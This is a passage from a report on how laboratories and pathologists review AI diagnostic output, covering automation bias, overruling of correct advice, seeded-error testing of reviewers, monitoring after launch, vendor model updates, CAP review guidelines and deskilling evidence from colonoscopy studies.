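A reviewer checking accurate software is looking for rare errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 Pap slides, about one normal reading in 200 was wrong, a lower error rate than any in this experiment. Better software makes the reviewer's task harder. Suppose a program makes 20 errors per 1,000 results and the reviewer misses 17% of them, so 3.4 reach patients. An improved version makes only five errors, but the reviewer misses 30% of them, so 1.5 reach patients. Patients are better off, but the reviewer does the same amount of work to catch 3.5 errors per 1,000 results instead of 16.6.

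### Spotting swapped samples

Staff who review blood results also look for samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. *Identifying mislabelled samples* (Farrell, 2021) compared their accuracy with that of machine learning models. Farrell simulated swaps using salt, urea and creatinine results, each paired with an earlier result from the previous seven days. Laboratory staff reviewed 500 of these pairs and classified 77.8% correctly. The best of eight models, a neural network, classified 92.1% of a larger set correctly, and a simple decision tree classified 86.5% correctly.

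The comparison gave the models an advantage because everything relevant was in the numbers, and staff couldn't look up the patient's treatment or phone the ward, as they might in a real laboratory. Still, many laboratories rely on someone looking at an unexpected change in the numbers and deciding whether it is plausible. Farrell's result suggests that people aren't especially good at this, so manual review of results that fail a delta check is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

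### Evidence from other parts of medicine

Outside the laboratory, the most cited source is *Automation bias* (2012), a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. In the studies it covers, between 6% and 11% of consultations with a decision aid were negative. None of these studies was in pathology, and most didn't involve images. Rosbach and colleagues see the match with their own 7% as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across settings. That conclusion seems too strong, because the rate depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong and how often people start out right. Similar figures from very different experiments may be a coincidence.

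They also credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with the finding that wrong advice raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The figure comes from Goddard and colleagues, who pooled a handful of studies and found a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone are wrong 20% of the time, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%, not 46%.

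Experiments in radiology have found much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

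*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with nine readers. On some of the brain scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst) where there was none. The table shows how often readers gave the right answer in the two experiments.

| Experience | Mammograms, right advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false alarm from AI |
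|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False alarms had no measured effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, but wrong suggestions reduced the most experienced mammogram readers' correct answers by almost half. Differences in method explain part of this gap. The mammogram experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so the fall combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, whereas the brain-scan experiment compared wrong advice with none. The tasks also differed, because the mammogram readers had to choose between several neighbouring categories of suspicion, where a wrong suggestion can look reasonable. Each brain-scan figure comes from only 30 ratings, so a moderate effect on the experts could have gone undetected.

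Experience doesn't always help people catch the AI's mistakes. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 people read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The software slightly helped the 44 weaker readers with easy cancers, but it reduced the six best readers' detection of the hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points. A plausible reason is that the software often failed to mark these cancers, which only the best readers would have found alone. A laboratory that gives AI review to its most skilled people may therefore guard against false alarms but still lose some of those people's ability to find what the software misses.

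*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Based on the figures for all participants, the AI would raise average accuracy if it was right in more than about a quarter of cases. Almost any usable product is right more often than that, so an improvement in average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch errors.

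People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label. So part of what researchers call automation bias is probably just a tendency to follow second opinions, and a laboratory would have some of the same trouble if the screen showed a colleague's provisional diagnosis.

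### When people overrule correct advice

Automation bias gets most of the attention, but reviewers can also make results worse by rejecting advice that is right.

Farrell ran a second experiment in *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2022). Laboratory staff saw a neural network's classification of each sample as swapped or not, along with the blood results behind it, and made the final decision. Half of the 510 samples were swapped. Alone, the network detected 90.6% of the swaps and correctly passed 94.5% of the other samples. With staff deciding, those figures fell to 73.7% and 88.6%, and about 43 more swaps were missed.

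In the lung cancer study, too, pathologists made more errors by rejecting the AI's correct predictions than by following its wrong ones. The AI's prediction was right in nearly 98% of the assisted readings, but the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in only about 91%. The counts imply that pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis more than 300 times when the correct one was on the screen, and followed a wrong prediction 93 times. Rosbach and colleagues likewise thought the experts in their study were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the AI was right.

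*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as a laboratory reviewer's work does.

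The Paige Prostate results are more encouraging. The software alone detected 97.4% of the cancer slides and the assisted pathologists 96.6%, so the pathologists added nothing to sensitivity. But they raised specificity from 94.8% to 98.0%, though the higher figure counts every benign slide they deferred as correct. They could look at the tissue the software had marked and recognise a harmless gland, whereas Farrell's staff had only the same few numbers as the network. This fits the earlier point that a reviewer needs a way to reach the answer without the AI.

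The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, and many of the AI systems in them were weaker than today's. As algorithms improve, AI alone will outperform AI with a human reviewer on more laboratory tasks. Most reader studies wouldn't show this, because they compare assisted readers with unaided ones. To find out whether its reviewers improve on the software, a laboratory also has to score the software's unreviewed answers on the same cases.

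## Designing and testing the review step

### How many missed cases get through

A reviewer changes the number of missed cases in two ways, by finding some of the disease the AI missed and by wrongly dismissing some of the disease it found. A laboratory can estimate what is left with this formula:

Missed disease released = (cases the AI misses × chance the reviewer also misses them) + (cases the AI finds × chance the reviewer dismisses them)

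Suppose a laboratory handles 10,000 cases a year, 500 of them with disease, and the AI's sensitivity is 96%. The AI finds 480 and misses 20. One reviewer catches 90% of those 20 misses, while another trusts the AI and catches only 40%. Each reviewer also dismisses 1% of the 480 correct detections, or about five cases.

| Reviewer | AI misses that get through | Correct detections dismissed | Total missed |
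|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 90% of AI misses | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Catches 40% of AI misses | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The trusting reviewer reduces the number of missed patients by three across 10,000 cases. If that reviewer dismissed 1.7% of the correct detections instead of 1%, this gain would disappear, though the review might still remove some false alarms.

The formula shouldn't use the reviewer's accuracy when working alone, because that can overstate how often they will catch the AI's mistakes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies from the larynx with and without AI. Alone, they missed 17% of the invasive cancers. The AI missed six cancers, which gave the eight pathologists 48 chances in total to catch one of its misses. At their unaided rate they would have overlooked about eight, but with the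 AI they overlooked 19.

In 14 of those 19 readings, the pathologist had also missed the cancer when working alone. These were difficult slides, with crushed tissue, awkwardly angled cuts or a cancer growing under a normal surface. In the other five, the pathologist had found the cancer alone and then missed it with the AI. So the cancers the AI missed were harder than average to find, and its answer also influenced the person checking it. The pathologists still did better overall with the AI, missing 11% of the cancers.

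When the AI agrees with a reviewer's wrong answer, the reviewer can become even less likely to correct it. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. A laboratory therefore needs to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch when they can see the AI's answers.

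### When to show the AI's answer

A pathologist can read a case before seeing the AI's answer, see the answer from the start, or check only what the AI has picked out. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European radiology society, reports that showing the AI's marks from the start made reading chest scans faster than showing them afterwards, and only slightly less accurate.

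*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested when to show AI findings to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

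People who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, accuracy with correct advice was 96% for the group that saw the AI first and 94% for the other group. With wrong advice, it was 62% and 66%. These differences are small for an experiment with 19 people. Overall, the two groups scored 91% and 90%, and the AI alone scored 94%.

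The radiologists who recorded a first opinion revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. Most of these revisions were in cases where they had disagreed with the AI, but they still left about 95% of such disagreements unchanged. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably should have changed their minds more often. Recording a first opinion may protect people from the AI's errors partly by making them ignore its advice altogether.

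Endoscopists were more willing to reconsider in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), where they assessed lesions first without AI and then with it. About two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI disappeared, and they followed its advice more when it was right than when it was wrong. They judged one lesion at a time, which may have made the advice easier to weigh than it would be with 33 findings on every X-ray.

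*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only one study compared showing clinicians the AI's recommendation before and after they made their own assessment, and they did better when they saw the recommendation first. So the evidence doesn't show that clinicians are always more accurate when they make their own assessment first.

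In Fogliato and colleagues' study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, although the researchers had expected that recording an opinion first would slow people down. This step was harder to fit into a working laboratory. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, pathologists at English hospitals had to lock their report before opening the AI's output, and a colleague had to help settle most disagreements. One of the three centres managed only 11 cases this way because the data entry and compulsory second opinions took too long. Some of the data entry was for research, so a routine version should be quicker.

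The hospitals later let pathologists consult the AI at any point. Compared with the period before AI, the average time to a report fell by 30 hours at one centre and didn't change significantly at the other two. All three centres ordered extra stains for fewer cases. This was a before-and-after comparison, so factors other than the AI may explain some of the improvement.

A locked first report also differs slightly from what a pathologist would have written without AI. One pathologist in the English study noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain, but provisionally called the biopsy benign, expecting the AI to flag the area if it needed a stain. The AI flagged it, and it was a low-grade cancer. If the AI had missed it, the patient might have received a benign report even though the pathologist had noticed the suspicious area.

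For biopsies, where a missed cancer can do lasting harm, it makes sense for the pathologist to read the slide and record an opinion with a click or two before seeing the AI's result. For counts and percentages, showing the AI's figure from the start may be better if validation has shown that the software counts more accurately than the staff. Staff who write down their own number first may stick with it even when it is less accurate.

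### What to put on the screen

A confidence score should help reviewers decide when to be suspicious. In the laryngeal study, the screen showed the score as a percentage and labelled it "high" or "low". Pathologists could also turn on a heatmap. All six cancers that the AI missed had low scores. Less experienced pathologists still followed some of these wrong predictions, although everyone had received a video tutorial and a written guide.

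The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but didn't test it. People may learn to click it away. Another option is to withhold the AI's answer when confidence is low and tell the pathologist to read the slide without it. That would have removed all six wrong answers, along with some correct ones.

High confidence scores can also mislead reviewers. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the AI gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing the AI's certainty generally improved clinicians' accuracy but reduced it when the AI was highly certain. A laboratory should display confidence scores only if it has checked that predictions labelled "99%" are right about 99% of the time.

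Explanations are no more reliable as a remedy. Of the 13 studies that Jackson and colleagues found on explanations and performance, five showed an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its mistakes. A heatmap is useful for showing a pathologist where to look, but it can't point to a cancer that the algorithm hasn't detected.

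Offering several possible diagnoses can still lead doctors to adopt the AI's errors. *AISIM* (2025), a study of interface design, tested a tool that showed doctors the AI's top three suggestions. When all three were wrong, doctors using the tool had 3.8 times the odds of giving one of those answers as doctors working without it. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.6 to 8.8.

A blunt warning may help more, and it takes little effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants sorted simulated tissue samples with advice from an AI that was wrong about one type of sample. People given no information about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples, compared with 20% for people told the AI was 80% correct and 13% for people told it was 20% wrong, even though the two statements mean the same thing. The warning didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on the other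 samples.

It is less clear whether this works on professionals. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) reports a mammography pilot that attempted to influence radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand, with no significant difference between the groups. A specific local figure, such as "missed 6 of 200 cancers in our test", seems more likely to register than general advice to be careful, but a laboratory would have to test that.

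Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than when it was a neutral description of the findings. Wording such as "suspicious glands in sample 4" is therefore better than "report as cancer".

### Reasons and second readers

If the software asks for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish a case. Asking for a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees removes that incentive, but it is unknown whether it also makes people check more carefully. Rosbach and colleagues leave "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people stop and think before accepting advice, to future research.

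Reviewers who are asked to type a reason may all enter "agree with AI". A short menu of findings, such as "no atypical glands in any sample", at least makes them give a reason that refers to the tissue. The laboratory should measure how long reviewers take to choose an option during a trial. If they pick the same one for every benign case within a second of opening the menu, the menu is probably not worth keeping.

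Sending every disagreement to a second reader takes a lot of work. At the two English centres that completed this stage, 142 of 386 prostate cases went to a colleague under the rules. That is about seven second opinions for each of the 21 changed reports mentioned earlier, and about 28 for each of the five changes that could have affected treatment. Most of the changes were to the tumour's grade, so a laboratory could save time by sending on only the grading disagreements that would alter treatment.

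*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) cites a breast screening trial in which disputed cases rose by 38% when AI replaced one of two radiologists. In another evaluation, disputed cases rose by 11%, but the total number of human readings fell by 41%.

The study's own results on how people treat an AI's opinion are more encouraging. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer if that reading came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

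The eye-photograph study *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) points out that referring cases for further review when people and the AI disagree can't catch errors that both make.

A laboratory can therefore add review rules that don't depend on disagreement. In the department described in *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, a second gynaecological pathologist must review the routine pathologists' high-grade diagnoses before sign-out. This rule guards mainly against overdiagnosis. To catch shared misses, the second reader also has to see some cases diagnosed as benign, such as those where the AI's confidence was low or another test strongly suggested cancer.

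Ideally, the second reader should not know what the first reader or the AI concluded. In the English study, second readers knew the first opinion, because pathologists asking for advice normally explain what is worrying them. Sharing the first opinion is quicker and is reasonable for a question about grade. When the disagreement is over whether there is any cancer, an independent reading is worth the extra time.

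### Protecting reading time

Average accuracy can hide the effect of time pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate on their own, but those with AI relied on it and did as well as people who weren't rushed. Similarly, Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied more on AI under a countdown. A busy laboratory might therefore see no fall in its average accuracy even if its reviewers had largely stopped checking, and the harm would appear only in the cases where the AI was wrong.

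None of these experiments tested a workload limit as a remedy, so the laboratory has to set its own limit within any legal maximum. *Informatics applied to cytology* suggests comparing each screener's accuracy with their speed, and warns that people need time to learn a new system. Raising anyone's daily quota in the first few months would be unwise.

The schedule also has to include time for the second opinions. At the rate seen in England, a department with 20 prostate cases a day would send about seven to a colleague. At ten minutes each, these would take 70 minutes of a pathologist's day, and a manager who bought the software to save time may already have assigned that time to other work.

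### Testing people and software together

Before launch, the laboratory should test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong AI outputs placed among ordinary cases. Waiting for natural errors would take too long, since the AI in the example above missed only 20 cases of disease in a year.

Asking colleagues to re-read a batch of negative cases is a poor substitute for seeding errors. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, re-reading negative Pap slides catches only 30% of the misses at the mildest level of abnormality and none at higher levels. Most US laboratories using this method report sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies show a true sensitivity of around 80%. With seeded errors, the laboratory already knows the right answer and doesn't depend on the second reader to find it.

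The best seeded errors are mistakes the algorithm made on old cases during validation. If it missed six cancers, the test should include those six and similar cases from the archive. Relabelling an obvious tumour as benign is easier, but most pathologists would spot the error. A few obvious errors are still worth including because algorithms occasionally miss high-grade cancers.

Errors should also follow a pattern, because real algorithms tend to fail repeatedly on the same kind of specimen. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) used simulated tissue and made its fictitious AI wrong on all ten samples of one type and right on the other 50. A laboratory might concentrate the errors among small tumours or poorly stained slides. The set needs false alarms as well as misses and, for numerical results, errors large enough to cross a treatment threshold.

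Too many planted errors will reveal the test to reviewers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. At one planted error per 100 cases, a laboratory would need 3,000 cases to include 30 errors. At one per 20, it would need only 600, but reviewers would see errors much more often than in real work and would probably catch a larger share of them.

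The researchers gave each mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and identity number, added a suitable history and kept the results out of the official record. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal final report. Before launch, a laboratory can test the review step more safely on a copy of its computer system that has no connection to patients' records.

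Seeding test cases into a live system needs more care, because a technologist who sees a dangerously high potassium result might call a ward about a patient who doesn't exist. The laboratory should reserve a range of identity numbers for test cases, block those numbers from reports and bills, and send a dummy case through first to check that the block works. Someone who isn't being tested should keep the list of test cases and intercept urgent calls. Nobody should alter the AI's output for a current patient.

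A seeded error counts as caught if the reviewer's final answer is right. The laboratory should record requests for another stain or a second opinion separately, because they help only if the next step finds the error. It should also count how often reviewers overturn correct AI outputs. Having some reviewers read the same cases without AI shows how many misses the AI caused.

If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 62.7% to 90.5%. At those rates, reviewers would fail to catch between two and seven of the 20 AI misses in the earlier example, and those patients' disease would stay undetected. Catching 96 of 120 would narrow the interval to between 72% and 86%. Both intervals assume that every seeded error is different, so they wouldn't apply if six reviewers each read the same five errors.

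The laboratory should set a pass mark before the test. Suppose it can accept ten missed cases a year and expects reviewers to wrongly dismiss five of the AI's correct detections. Reviewers can then overlook no more than five of the AI's 20 misses, so they must catch at least 75%. A result of 24 out of 30 (80%) is above that mark, but the lower end of its confidence interval is well below it, so the laboratory should test more cases or improve the review step before launch.

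A short test is a poor measure of an individual reviewer's accuracy. Someone who catches 80% of errors on average has a 26% chance of missing two or more of the five errors in a test.

### When people know it is a test

A common objection to such tests is that people are more careful when they know someone is watching, and the mammography experiment supports it. In routine work, radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a research session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe attribute the difference mainly to how common cancer was in each setting, but the design can't separate that from the effect of the radiologists knowing they were in a study.

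People may also become too suspicious. In an audit reported in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Polish experts re-examined Pap slides that had apparently been misread at screening, mixed with other slides to disguise them. Of 830 added slides that had been read as normal at screening, the experts called 198 (24%) abnormal. Screening may have missed a lot of disease, but experts who know they are looking for mistakes may also call more borderline cells abnormal.

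Something similar may have happened at one of the English prostate centres. Pathologists reported a borderline category, suspicious but short of cancer, in 9.2% of cases when they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and in 3.9% when they could consult the AI throughout. The study suggests that those who committed first may have been "over-thinking" cases so that the AI wouldn't find something they had missed, though chance could also explain the difference.

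An announced test therefore probably shows reviewers near their best. If they fail it, the review step isn't ready, but a pass doesn't show how they will perform during routine work.

Tests hidden in routine work come closer to that, and they don't require deceiving staff about whether testing takes place. The radiologists in the mammography study had all agreed to take part. A laboratory can tell staff that test cases will appear over the next few months without saying which ones, and promise to use the results to improve the procedure, not to discipline anyone. Staff may be more careful as a result, but if the laboratory keeps adding test cases after launch, patients will benefit from that extra care.

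### A specimen procedure

This example is for a hospital that uses a cancer detector on prostate needle biopsies. Each laboratory should adapt the details to its own software, staff and test results.

1. A pathologist whom the laboratory director has authorised to report prostate biopsies reviews every case. The pathologist must first have taken the seeded-error test with the current software.
2. The pathologist reads the clinical history and examines all the tissue on every slide while the software hides the AI's output. The pathologist then records "benign", "atypical" or "malignant", with a grade for any cancer.
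3. The pathologist opens the AI's output for every slide and examines each marked area at high magnification. The absence of a mark is not a reason to change "atypical" or "malignant" to "benign".
4. The pathologist records the final diagnosis and the finding that supports it, whether or not it agrees with the AI.
5. A second pathologist reads the case before sign-out if any of these applies:
   - The first pathologist and the AI still disagree about whether there is cancer.
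   - The first pathologist has changed an opinion from "atypical" or "malignant" to "benign".
   - The AI reports low confidence on a case that the first pathologist calls benign.
   - The first pathologist and the AI disagree about the grade in a way that would change treatment.
6. The second pathologist works without seeing the first opinion or the AI's output, except when the only question is the grade. If the two pathologists disagree, they review the slides together and ask the lead prostate pathologist to decide if they still can't agree.
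7. If the software gives no result or the scan is blurred, the pathologist reads the glass slides and reports the case without AI. If this happens three times in a day, the pathologist tells the director, who decides whether to suspend the software.
8. A pathologist who runs out of time passes the remaining cases to a colleague or leaves them until the next day. Nobody shortens the first reading to clear a backlog.
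9. The computer system stores the first opinion, the AI's output as it appeared on the screen, the software version, the scanner, the final diagnosis and its reason. It also stores any extra stains, along with the name of each reviewer and the time of each step. Nobody can overwrite the first opinion.

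## Monitoring the check after launch, and what inspectors look for

A review step that passed its test before launch can get worse later. Reviewers may come to trust the software too much, the vendor may update it, or the laboratory may change its stain. The laboratory can watch for this using the records kept under the procedure above, but every obvious measure can look normal while errors are reaching patients.

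| Measure | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the AI's output | A low rate can mean good software or careless reviewers, and some overrides are wrong |
| Time per case | Reviews too short to cover the specimen | Easy cases are quick, and a case left open over lunch looks thorough |
| Disagreement with blind second reads | Errors that the first reviewer accepted | Second readers also miss things, and experts differ on borderline cases |
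| Amended reports | Errors that somebody found after release | A laboratory that never looks for errors amends few reports |
| Later biopsies and other follow-up | What the patient actually had | Results can take years, and few patients with a negative report have a biopsy |

Time per case is most useful for spotting reviews that can't have happened. A pathologist who opened and closed 12 prostate slides in 40 seconds, for example, can't have reviewed them, and no statistical test is needed to show it. Follow-up is slow, but a laboratory can get more from it by listing, each month, the patients whose benign biopsy was followed by a cancer diagnosis, and checking what the AI showed the first time. The list will leave out patients who went to another hospital.

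### Why a low override rate can mislead

Suppose two laboratories each review 1,000 AI-assisted cases a month, and reviewers at both change two results.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI errors | 2 | 30 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Errors among the 998 accepted cases | 0 | 28 |
| Errors expected in a blind sample of 300 accepted cases | 0 | about 8 |

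Laboratory A, with excellent software and attentive reviewers, can have the same low override rate as Laboratory B, with mediocre software and reviewers who accept almost everything. A blind second reading of a sample of accepted cases can tell them apart. Even if the second readers at Laboratory B overlooked a third of the errors in the sample, they would still find five or six.

The computer should pick the sample at random, and the second reader should see neither the AI's output nor the first diagnosis. A third person settles disagreements, because some will be the second reader's mistakes. A laboratory that can't spare the time for 300 second reads at once could do 25 a month. At Laboratory B's error rate, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one error within three months.

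Someone should also check whether the overrides were right. In the experiment on swapped blood samples described earlier, staff made the results worse by rejecting correct advice. The override rate alone would not have shown this, because frequent overrides can look like careful checking.

Laboratories have few published figures to compare with their own. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, from June 2025, noted that its authors knew of no reports detailing AI in pathologists' everyday work. A laboratory's best comparison is therefore its own results from the first months after launch.

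### When to test the software again

The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* recommends monitoring a model for performance drift whenever the scanner, staining, software, patient population or workflow changes. A change in reviewers' working conditions, such as a higher daily quota or a new screen layout, is a reason to repeat the test with seeded errors, because it could affect how many errors reviewers catch.

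Some drift happens without any obvious event. The share of cases the software flags is a warning sign that is easy to track, because counting flags doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the software normally flags 10% of 1,000 cases a week, the count will fall between about 72 and 128 almost every week if only chance is involved. A count of 150 needs investigating, although the cause may be harmless, such as a new cancer clinic sending its biopsies.

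This measure is poor at detecting missed cancers. If 50 of those 1,000 cases are malignant and the software starts missing five more of them, the flags fall from 100 to 95, which looks like normal weekly variation. Blind second reads and control slides are more likely to reveal the problem.

When performance does change, the laboratory can narrow down the cause with old material:

- Run the software on stored images. If the outputs have changed, the software has changed.
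- Rescan old slides. If the outputs change only now, suspect the scanner, or slides that have faded in storage.
- Cut and stain new sections from old tissue blocks. If the trouble appears only at this step, suspect the stain or the way staff cut the sections.

If all three give the old results, the patients may have changed instead.

### When the vendor changes the model

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. The FDA reviews it along with the device.

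For example, a plan might let a company retrain its prostate algorithm to work with a second scanner, as long as sensitivity on a reserved set of slides stays above 95% and specificity falls by no more than two percentage points. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. The plan doesn't cover releasing a version that fails, or one that adds a use the plan doesn't mention, such as bladder biopsies.

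A change can meet these limits and still cause problems in a particular laboratory. At a laboratory with 9,000 benign prostate biopsies a year, a two-percentage-point fall in specificity would give pathologists 180 more false alarms to examine. Each laboratory should therefore test the new version locally before using it, even when the FDA has agreed to the change.

It can do this by running both versions on the same cases for a few weeks while reviewers see only the old version's output. Suppose the versions agree on 1,960 of 2,000 cases. Pathologists need to examine only the other 40 to find out which version does better, though this won't reveal errors that both make. They should consider the kinds of error as well as the number. If the new version is right in 30 of the 40 but misses four high-grade cancers that the old one found, most laboratories should keep the old one.

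The laboratory has that choice only if the contract allows it. A laboratory should ask for advance notice of updates, a description of what changed, a test copy, and the right to stay on the old version while it checks the new one. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, running the same stored images every morning would reveal many unannounced changes. If the vendor insists on an update that performs worse, the laboratory can narrow the uses it allows, adjust the threshold if permitted, or stop using the product.

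Reviewers also need to know when the software is updated. A pathologist who has learned that it misses small tumours will search for them, and may keep doing so after an update has fixed that weakness and introduced a different one.

The FDA has also sought advice on how to measure AI devices once they are in use. The Association for Pathology Informatics (2025) submitted recommendations on what should trigger action, how to respond, and how to oversee the interaction between people and AI. Overseeing this interaction matters because a manufacturer could monitor its algorithm without learning anything about the people reviewing its output.

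### CAP's guideline on reviewing cases

Pathologists reviewed each other's cases long before AI. In April 2026, CAP and the Association of Directors of Anatomic and Subspecialty Pathology updated their guideline on these reviews. CAP's *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) summarises the guideline, which strongly recommends that pathologists have procedures for reviewing cases to find disagreements and possible errors, and that they review cases in time to help the patient. Both recommendations are based on evidence of moderate certainty. A review is timely if the pathologist finishes it, and corrects the diagnosis if necessary, before treatment begins.

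The guideline adds four good practice statements. Laboratories should document procedures that suit their own setting, monitor the results periodically, act when reviews show poor agreement, and use established grading systems where grading is the problem. Systems with fewer grades often work better, as long as the divisions between grades matter for treatment.

CAP's ideal is a second review before sign-out by an independent reviewer with at least as much expertise as the first. Blind review of a sample of AI-assisted cases can meet that standard, and if the first pathologist missed a cancer, the second can correct the report before it goes out. Reviewing the same cases six months later would give the laboratory the same error rate but do less for the patient. CAP also wants a psychologically safe setting, which is hard to achieve if managers use each disagreement to rank their staff.

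The error rates in the evidence ranged from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the kind of case and the method of review. A laboratory therefore can't compare its error rate with a published one unless the methods match. If it introduced AI and switched from random to targeted review in the same month, its error rate could increase severalfold because reviewers were looking at harder cases.

CAP's panel asked whether AI increases or decreases the rate of error reduction, but none of the guideline's six statements recommends for or against using AI. The blog post *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026) describes the AI literature in the review as small. The panel last searched the literature in October 2024, so it missed many recent studies. The guideline is voluntary, and CAP's *Guideline Updates Target Diagnostic Errors with Structured Review* (2026) says CAP will reassess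 it at least every five years, which is a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

People who rely on software every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared these with unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced.

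Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the launch and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Zhou points out that it is unclear whether all the later patients were assigned to unaided examination at random, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods, though one difference makes the fall more striking, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop wasn't statistically significant, and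 the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below their unaided rate before the launch. AI usually raises detection, so the doctors may have become worse even with its help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

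A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
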